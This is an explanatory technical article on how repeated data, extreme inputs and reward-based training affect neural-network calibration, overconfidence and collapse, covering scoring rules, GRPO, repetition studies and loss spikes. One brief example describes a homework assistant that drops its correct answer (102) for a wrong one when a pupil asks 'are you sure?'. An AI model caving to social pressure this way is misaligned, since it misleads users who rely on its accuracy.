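# How repetitive and extreme data make neural networks overconfident, self-doubting or prone to collapse

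## What confidence means in a learned model and how training sets it

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Training runs the network on examples or grades its attempts, and after each round adjusts the weights slightly to make better outputs more likely. Networks that choose between options, including the large language models behind chatbots, assign each option a probability, which people read as the network's confidence. This confidence is useful to the extent that it matches accuracy. If about 99% of the scans labelled with 99% confidence are labelled correctly, a radiologist can move through them quickly and look again at those labelled with 60% confidence.

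Training can produce or spoil the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that sees the same examples many times, examples with extreme values, or far more of one category than another can become much more confident than its accuracy justifies. Faulty or missing rewards can make it abandon correct answers or give the same reply to everything. Some of these problems come from overfitting, which means learning the chance details of a training set along with its patterns. Others come from the rule that scores the answers, the procedure that estimates which way to adjust the weights, or a training signal that has faded to nothing, and fixing overfitting does little for those.

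### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each option, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Doubling all three logits doubles the gaps, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, shrinks the gaps instead. A language model applies softmax across its whole vocabulary of tokens, or word pieces, each time it adds one to the text.

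Training also needs a number for how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j$, where the target $y$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The sum then reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct option: 0.67 costs 0.4, and 0.01 costs 4.6. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out how this loss changes with each logit, and the answer is very simple:

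$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

The gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If the first of the three options above is correct, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the first rises and the other two fall, each in proportion to its error.

The gradient on the logits reaches zero only when the prediction matches the target. If the data contain ten identical inputs, seven labeled A and three labeled B, the average gradient on A's logit is $p_A - 0.7$, which is zero when the network gives A a probability of 0.7. Targets can also be probabilities produced by a second, "teacher" network. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that the true gradient then reaches zero once the student's logits equal the teacher's. But if every copy of an input has the same label, the target is exactly 1,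 and no finite logits can produce a probability of 1. The gradient shrinks as the probability rises, to a magnitude of 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, but never reaches zero.

Most real data look more like the second case, since an ambiguous input usually appears once, with one label. A flexible enough network can give that label a probability near 1 by memorising it, which means fitting the particular example instead of the pattern it shares with others. The loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on new examples levels off and then rises, and engineers recognise overfitting by this widening gap.

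### Calibration, and two ways to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. There is a good argument that cross-entropy training should calibrate a model by default. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Shifting its probabilities down to 60% would lower its loss (by about 0.023 per question, if there are two options), and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family of simple ones would lower its loss in this way. They assume that training finds these adjustments, which is a fairly weak assumption. In their tests on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters,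 base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were not reliably calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first, on this theory because a model can hardly predict its own answer before it has done the reasoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a single rescaling of the model's probabilities.

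The argument holds only if the training data are representative of the task, a condition that Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) state explicitly in *Know When You're Wrong*. Minimising cross-entropy pulls a model towards the frequencies in its data, and those frequencies are wrong for the task if the data contain one example a thousand times.

For a language model, it also matters which kind of confidence is measured, because different measures need not agree. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence computed from token probabilities, for instance by multiplying them along the answer, from a figure the model writes out in words and from the rate of agreement among several sampled answers.

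The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Here it is for ten answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
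| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.60, a difference of only 0.14, because the underconfident group partly offsets the overconfident one. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model can easily be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Ma and colleagues therefore also use a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, which gives 0.24 here.

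Two well-known flaws of ECE are that its value depends on how one draws the groups and that a low value does not make a model useful. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 0.7 confidence has an ECE of zero if 70% of the pictures are cats (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*).

The Brier score grades each answer separately, so it needs no groups. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Suppose the true chance is $q$. The expected score is

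$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The other is zero only at $p = q$, so the best report is the true probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, relies on this result to encourage honest forecasts. With $q = 0.7$, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. This depends on squaring the gap between $p$ and the outcome. Without squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for false certainty, so exaggerating would lower the penalty. For the ten answers in the table, the Brier score is 0.346. It would have been 0.225 if the model had reported its actual accuracies, 0.5 and 0.75.

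The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for this reason. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a rule that weather forecasters could not game, and wrote that anyone hoping to beat it with only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy is another, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The binary Brier score penalizes a confident error by at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability on the true outcome approaches zero. Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2 because he added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain.

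### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model without the target answer that cross-entropy training needs. The model produces an answer, something grades it, and the update makes well-graded answers more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The grade is called the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, which is a program or another model that checks, for example, whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Verifiers make mistakes, and a wrong answer that the verifier rewards is called a false positive.

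Much current work uses an algorithm named GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and grades each one against the rest of the group. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of ten answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5, though the division introduces a bias of its own. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages and with a cap on the size of each step. If all ten answers earn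 the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds even when every answer is wrong.

Two further quantities help to monitor the policy's probabilities. Entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, measures how spread out they are. With two options it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 at 90 to 10, and zero for a single certain choice. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so low entropy alone doesn't show overconfidence. For example, a model that always answers 102 to 17 × 6 has zero entropy and is right. The KL anchor penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j \pi_j \log(\pi_j / \pi_{\text{ref},j})$, which is zero when the two models agree and 0.37 when the policy has moved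 from an even split to 90 to 10. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. Some later recipes, such as the one in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), drop it so that the model can explore more freely.

Training on rewards can push a model toward certainty even when cross-entropy training would not. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time, with nothing in the wording to show when. Cross-entropy training settles at a probability of 0.7 for A. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that answers A with probability $p$ receives an expected reward of $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Always answering A maximizes reward, but as a measure of confidence, a probability of 1 is 0.3 too high. The unsquared penalty above creates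 the same incentive.

### Overconfidence, self-doubt and collapse

A model is overconfident on a set of answers when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. For example, an app that identifies plants with 95% confidence but gets only 70% right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A single wrong answer at 95% confidence does not establish overconfidence, because a calibrated model also gets about one in twenty such answers wrong.

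A model shows self-doubt, in the behavioural sense used here, when it declines to give, abandons or keeps rechecking answers it can get right. For example, a homework assistant correctly gives 102 for 17 × 6, then changes its answer to 112 when the pupil types "are you sure?" To count such cases, a researcher needs evidence that the model could have answered correctly, such as a correct first attempt, or a correct answer when declining is no longer an option. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, study the rechecking kind and define it by the tokens a model spends verifying an answer that is already correct. Self-doubt is distinct from underconfidence, which means stating a probability lower than accuracy. A model that reports 60% confidence but is right 80% of the time is underconfident, even if it never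 declines, abandons or rechecks an answer.

Collapse covers a lasting fall in true performance, as against a dip that training soon repairs, and also a state in which outputs hardly depend on the input. A shop's chatbot that suggests restarting the device, whether the customer has a cracked screen or wants a refund, is in that state. Entropy can miss it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the overall variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ into a part that depends on the input $X$ and a part that does not:

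$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The usual entropy measurements track the last term, the variety among responses to one prompt. The chatbot could score high on this term by phrasing its advice in fifty ways, even if $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, was near zero. Wang and colleagues test for this by computing how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then checking whether the probability is highest under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, fully collapsed reasoning passes this check about 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

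### Changed weights and changed context

The homework assistant's retreat from 102 required no training. A language model's output depends on both its weights and its context, the text in front of it, so a new line of text can change its confidence a lot while its weights stay fixed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then showed it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. Gemma switched answers in 13.1% of cases when the prompt displayed its first answer and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it.

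An adaptive model, by contrast, is one whose weights change with the data or feedback it receives, in training or after deployment. A system that only adds past feedback to its prompt can look the same from outside. *CLaaS* (2026), which studies continual weight updates, uses such a system as its baseline. Once the prompt passes 20,000 tokens, the system discards the oldest feedback and loses whatever that feedback contributed. Testing what the weights have retained therefore requires removing the text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares a frozen model that reads a whole document, the same model given only the document's last stretch, and a model that updates some weights while reading and then answers from that last stretch alone. Any advantage of the third over the second comes from information retained in the weights.

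## Repeated training examples

Neural networks often train on the same example more than once. Engineers call one full pass over the data an epoch, and training on a small dataset may take many. Even a single epoch can contain repeats, because datasets collected from the web can include several copies of the same page. A second copy adds no new information about the world, but training still updates the weights as it would for a new example.

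### One observation counted as ten

Suppose a factory tests one part from a new supplier and the part works. How likely is the next part to work? If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the estimate after $s$ successes in $n$ tests is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one success in one test gives an estimated success probability of 2/3 (67%). If a software fault records that test ten times and an engineer counts ten successes, the estimate rises to 11/12 (92%), even though nobody has tested another part.

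Double counting distorts the estimate most when there is little evidence. Ten working parts justify an estimate of 11/12 (92%), and entering each of them ten times raises it only to 101/102 (99%).

Gradient descent has a similar effect, although the network stores no such tally. Suppose a model has a single logit $z$, which starts at 0, and trains on one example whose correct label is 1. The model's probability for that label, $p$, starts at 0.5. The gradient is $p - 1$, so with a learning rate of 1 each update adds $1 - p$ to the logit. The probability rises to 0.62 after one update on this example, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The first two values are close to 2/3 and 11/12.

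Aitchison (2024) explains in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that an example the model has never seen gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, so training on it lowers that loss. By the second pass, the weights have already moved towards the example's label, and its loss no longer represents the loss on new data. Training then minimises the loss on the sample, which is lowest when the model gives every recorded label a probability of 1. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) made the same case less formally, describing training for $E$ epochs as roughly like one pass over $E$ shuffled copies of the dataset, which is $E$ times less diverse than fresh data of the same length.

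Aitchison's argument assumes a small learning rate and no duplicates in the data. It does not establish whether one pass is enough to learn the task. The same double counting can occur when a continually learning system replays stored experience.

### Logits that grow after the answers are right

Confidence keeps rising even after a network classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a one-layer, two-class model gives each training example a logit of 2 in favour of the right class. Its confidence is 0.88 and its loss is 0.127. Doubling all its weights changes none of its answers, but the logit becomes 4, the confidence 0.98 and the loss 0.018. Doubling them again gives a confidence of 0.9997 and a loss of 0.0003. Training can always lower the loss a little further by enlarging the weights. The larger weights also raise the model's confidence on new inputs, without making it more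 accurate.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study logistic regression, which is essentially a one-layer classifier, with at least as many adjustable weights as training examples and partly random labels. Such a model can fit every training label, including the improbable ones. They prove that if training never stops, the weights grow without limit, the loss on new data goes to infinity and a constant calibration error remains. If training stops at the right time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. The proof shows that a good stopping time exists, but finding the exact time it uses requires knowing the true weights.

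*Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) describes deep networks that predict whether a user will click on an item and suddenly overfit at the start of the second epoch. The paper's hypothesis is that the first epoch changes the internal representations of the training examples, making them unlike those of new examples. In the second epoch, the later layers quickly adapt to the changed representations, which are of little use for new users and items.

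### The most damaging number of repeats

Most of the text that language models train on is unique, but some documents appear many times. Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating a small fraction of the data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones were undertrained. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using training budgets that grow with model size.

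They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters (adjustable weights), on educational web text, with 20 tokens per parameter in the standard run. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents, each repeated $R$ times and shuffled among the rest. Because the 10% share was fixed, more repeats meant a smaller pool. For the largest model, this share was about 690 million tokens, which could be, for example, 69 million tokens appearing ten times each or 690,000 appearing a thousand times each. They then measured each model's loss on about 150 million tokens that no model had trained on.

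This held-out loss was worst at an intermediate repeat count. It peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model, with a pool of about 50,000 tokens, and at about 155 repeats for the largest, with a pool of 4.5 million. The worst repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, and training for a quarter as long or four times as long barely changed it. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because beyond about 60 billion parameters the fitted formula gives an impossible worst repeat count of less than one.

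At its worst, repetition raised the loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%, depending on the run. That looks minor, but Chudnovsky and colleagues also worked out how much computing a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to their six standard runs without repetition, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5\, C^{-0.317}$$

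On this curve, the largest model's worst run did no better than a clean run with 67% of the computing. Repetition in a tenth of the data therefore wasted about a third of the largest model's computing, compared with 19% for the smallest model. The curve is shallow, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing. Cutting $C$ by a third raises the second term by only 14%, and for the largest model that term is about a fifth of the total loss. The figure of a third is a rough estimate because the curve has three constants fitted to six runs, but the existence of a peak is much better established.

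Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce this peak in damage in the middle using linear regression, where the cause is easier to see. Their learner observes only some of the features that determine the outcome, so the effect of the hidden ones looks like noise. For example, a model might predict house prices from floor area without knowing which houses have a sea view. The effect of the view averages out over many different houses, but if one house with a view appears ten times, its ten errors are identical and cannot cancel.

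The simplest case is an average of 100 measurements, each with an error of variance 1. With 100 separate measurements, the variance of the average is 0.010. If ten of them are copies of one measurement, the shared error counts ten times, which multiplies its variance by 100:

$$\frac{90 + 10^2}{100^2} = 0.019$$

The error variance has nearly doubled, although only a tenth of the data are copies. The general formula for the expected test loss has the same structure:

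$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \left[1 + \text{tr}\left(B^{-1}(C_u + r^2 C_d)B^{-1}\right)\right], \qquad B = C_u + rC_d$$

Here $\beta_{\text{out}}$ holds the effects of the hidden features, $C_u$ and $C_d$ summarise the observed features of the unique and repeated examples, and $r$ is the number of copies. The copies contribute to $B$, the learner's weighting of the data, in proportion to $r$, but to the noise in proportion to $r^2$.

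The damage from repetition falls again at high repeat counts because a model with many weights can fit a handful of constantly repeated examples exactly and still have most of its capacity for everything else. A few repeats of a large pool also do little harm, because no example weighs much more than it should. The damage is greatest when the pool is too big to memorise without using much of the model's capacity and is repeated often enough to distort the fit. A larger model can memorise a larger pool, so the damage peaks at fewer repeats of more text.

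The language-model experiment measured loss but not calibration. Cross-entropy on new text can rise because a model is overconfident or because its predictions are worse in other ways, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

### Effects on calibration

More direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text trains further on a smaller, specialised set. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.145 to 0.204. After ten epochs, most answers had a confidence above 0.9.

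They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a solution, which is not quite the probability that its final answer is right. The absolute errors are therefore less informative than the difference between them. The comparison also covers only two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run.

The model also assigned much lower probability to other ways of solving a problem. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. On the reference solutions to the GSM8K test, it was roughly four and a half times as high after ten epochs as after three. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient. A problem may have several good solutions, but the training set usually contains only one, and every pass raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of all the alternatives.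 The model can still reach the right answer using the solution it learned. The researchers call this over-memorisation, to distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which accuracy also falls.

Accuracy did fall on less familiar problems, from an average of 60.2% to 58.1% across six other tests of mathematics and science. A harmless-looking opening sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" also hurt performance more after ten epochs than after three.

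Repetition seems to harm calibration most when facts are rare. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once in the set. After one epoch on the final 4,000 examples, calibration error was about the same whatever the share. After three or five epochs, it rose with the share of once-seen combinations. In the factory example, too, copies distorted the estimate most when there was only one real test. The match is only suggestive, because calibration error alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

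With one epoch, training data with more combinations that appeared only once led to more correct formulas for materials absent from that data. This advantage disappeared with three or five epochs. Extra epochs helped when most combinations were common and hurt when most were rare.

Repeating training examples can worsen a model's calibration while reducing its false statements. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, but the share of false biographies among those the model wrote freely fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the extra repeats.

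Their starting point is a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and leaving out two small terms, it states that

$$\text{rate of false statements} \geq \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

A calibrated model reserves some probability for facts it has not seen, and the statements it generates from that share are mostly plausible errors. Repeating training examples moves the probability back to familiar facts. In the extreme case, a model that recites one true biography forever never writes a false one, but it is useless and badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns warn of a milder problem, in which a model brings up the repeated facts too often. The benefit also depends on timing. Late repetition helped two T5 models but increased false statements in two GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models, which have a different architecture, improved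 by 8–10% when the repetition came first.

### When repetition helps

The strongest case for repetition comes from long worked solutions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave each model 51,200 updates and varied how many different solutions it saw. Other models had written the solutions, which were up to 10,000 tokens long. Olmo3-7B did 12 to 26 percentage points better on three hard tests when it saw 400 solutions 128 times than when it saw 51,200 solutions once. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests for Olmo3-7B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the share of training tokens that each model's top prediction matched.

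| Epochs | Solutions | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B tokens matched | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B's test accuracy rose even though its loss on held-out solutions also rose and the entropy of its predictions fell, which are usually signs of severe overfitting. Accuracy and loss can rise together because accuracy depends on the final answer, while cross-entropy loss also depends on the probability of every token leading to it. Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure calibration error, and a model can become more overconfident even as its accuracy improves.

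Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Repetition seems to have taught the model to carry a long argument to a conclusion, which all the training solutions do. It helped even when every solution in the training set reached a wrong answer. After 16 epochs on such solutions, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 23.4% after training on correct ones. This suggests that the models were not mainly learning facts from the examples. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full cause as an open problem.

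Their results can be reconciled with those of Ruan and colleagues. In both experiments, long training made held-out solutions less probable without a matching fall in accuracy, at least in the larger models. The experiments differed in how much the models still had to learn after the first pass. LLaMA made most of its progress on the grade-school problems, which needed short solutions, in the first epoch. One pass was not enough to teach the habit that the long solutions required. Repetition helps while a model is still learning what the examples share. After that, it mostly fits the details of individual examples, and in Qwen3-4B further passes eventually erased more than half of the accuracy gained.

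### Removing copies, limiting epochs and stopping early

Deduplication removes extra copies of documents before training. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) says early studies of repetition encouraged developers to deduplicate aggressively and to favour new tokens over repeated ones. It argues that the rule against repetition applies mainly to huge web collections and may not hold for small, carefully chosen sets. Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, kept improving for up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

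Software finds exact copies easily but misses many paraphrases and lightly edited templates. The same evidence can also be repeated in new words, for example when a model trains on text that another model wrote. Chudnovsky and colleagues' results cover only exact copies. They imply that developers should check how often each document recurs as well as what share of the data is repeated, since when 10% of the data was repeated, the damage varied greatly with the number of repeats.

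Deduplication can also distort probabilities by removing independent observations that happen to agree. If seven of ten patients with the same symptoms have flu and three have pneumonia, keeping one record of each kind would teach a model a probability of 0.5 for flu instead of 0.7. The aim is to remove only copies of the same observation.

When there is too little text for a single pass, developers need to know how many epochs are safe. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times was almost as good as using new text. Their formula gives each further pass less value, down to nothing, but never lets a pass do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a cost for overfitting. In its simplest version, their formula for the loss is

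$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}} + P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. The first three terms are the unavoidable loss, the cost of a small model and the cost of too little training. The last is the cost of repetition. It doubles if the model is twice as large or the dataset half the size, so no fixed number of epochs can be safe for every model. A more detailed version, fitted to hundreds of training runs, has this cost growing faster than the number of repeats.

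For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, Muennighoff's version of the formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues' detailed version gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a lower perplexity (17.7 against 19.3).

They also tested weight decay, which counteracts the growth of the logits by shrinking all the weights slightly at each update. Weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70%. Early stopping has a related effect because it ends training before the weights grow very large. For logistic regression and similar problems, Wu and colleagues prove that stopping early and penalising large weights give solutions that differ by at most 45 degrees in direction and by a limited factor in size.

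Engineers decide when to stop training by watching a held-out validation set, and the best stopping point depends on what they measure. In one of Ruan and colleagues' runs, validation perplexity was best at epoch 2 and validation accuracy at epoch 9. The later checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher on familiar kinds of problem and 2.7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity is still within a set limit. For long worked solutions, Kopiczko and colleagues instead suggest adding epochs until the model predicts almost every training token correctly. That rule is designed for accuracy and does not prevent overconfidence. Temperature scaling can reduce the overconfidence afterwards, but it cannot restore solutions that training has made improbable.

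Two other remedies from Ruan and colleagues allow longer training. One averages the weights from epochs 3 and 10, which gave 78.5% on GSM8K, better than either checkpoint alone, and 61.4% on the six less familiar tests. The other multiplies each token's loss by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens it already predicts confidently count for less. This cut perplexity at epoch 10 by more than half. However, the weighted loss is not a proper scoring rule. If A is right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 0.62, so a model that minimised it perfectly would be underconfident.

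## Extreme inputs and unequal class frequencies

A single example with extreme enough values can dominate training even if it appears only once. Suppose a model must summarise ten measurements, nine zeros and one 100, with a single number $m$. Under squared error, the loss is $\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$, and each measurement pulls $m$ towards itself in proportion to its distance. The zeros together pull down with a force of $9m$ and the 100 pulls up with a force of $100 - m$, so they balance at $m = 10$, the mean. Under absolute error, every measurement pulls equally hard at any distance, so the nine zeros outweigh the 100 and the best $m$ is 0, the median.

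Statisticians call a loss robust if it limits the pull of distant points on the estimate. The Huber loss behaves like squared error up to a chosen distance and grows linearly beyond it. If the data are nine 0s and one 100 and that distance is 1, the 100 pulls with a force of only 1, and the estimate is $m = 0.11$. This is better than the mean of 10 if the 100 is a typing error, because the answer should then be near 0. But if the numbers are insurance claims, the mean is the right premium, and an insurer that charged the median would collect nothing.

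Cross-entropy already limits the pull of an example on the logits, because the gradient $p - y$ is never larger than 1 in size. The weights have no such protection. If $h$ is the list of numbers entering the last layer, the gradient on that layer's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,h^{\top}$$

For the same error, an input $h$ that is 100 times larger gives a gradient 100 times larger. The resulting update changes the example's own logits by 10,000 times as much, because this change is proportional to the squared length of $h$.

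### Loss spikes

Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. The loss spiked more than 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, according to *ZClip* (2025), the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches (a batch is the group of examples used for one update). Later experiments show that unusual batches, which this remedy would skip, are only part of the cause.

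Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that a few tokens accounted for most of the increase in loss during spikes in small language models. In the worst case, a model with 162 million parameters had to complete "Command" as "Commandery". It gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that one token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches only postponed the spikes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the underlying instability is in the weights and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates.

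*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes similar evidence from a much larger run, the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The engineers resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. When they went back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. If the replay used the same batches, as the word "replay" implies, those batches were harmful only to a model in a particular state. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes that the developers could not trace to any training example.

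The usual optimizer, Adam, helps to explain why the state matters. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and its step is the first divided by the square root of the second. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch produces a gradient of 100. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which control how slowly the two averages change, the step is

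$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100}{\sqrt{0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100^2}} = \frac{10.9}{3.3} = 3.3$$

times its normal size. A thousand steps later, the average square is still so high that ordinary gradients produce less than half the normal step. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the average square reacts faster, and the outlier's own step is only half the normal size.

Spikes can also start without any outlier. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traced seven spikes in a small language model to Adam's running average of squared gradients. When gradients become small, this average shrinks, Adam divides by a smaller number, and the steps become unstable. Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes. *COPUS* (2026) describes a related delay. When engineers increase the batch size and learning rate together, the average still reflects the old gradients for a few steps.

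### Gradient clipping and filtering

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a threshold $\lambda$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Clipping the outlier in the Adam example from 100 to 2 would keep the step at 1.1 times its normal size. Most large runs clip the gradient of the whole network at a fixed threshold, often 1. In the *K2-Horizon* run, clipping affected about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training. That phase still had 83 spikes on the path to the final model and 184 on branches that the engineers abandoned.

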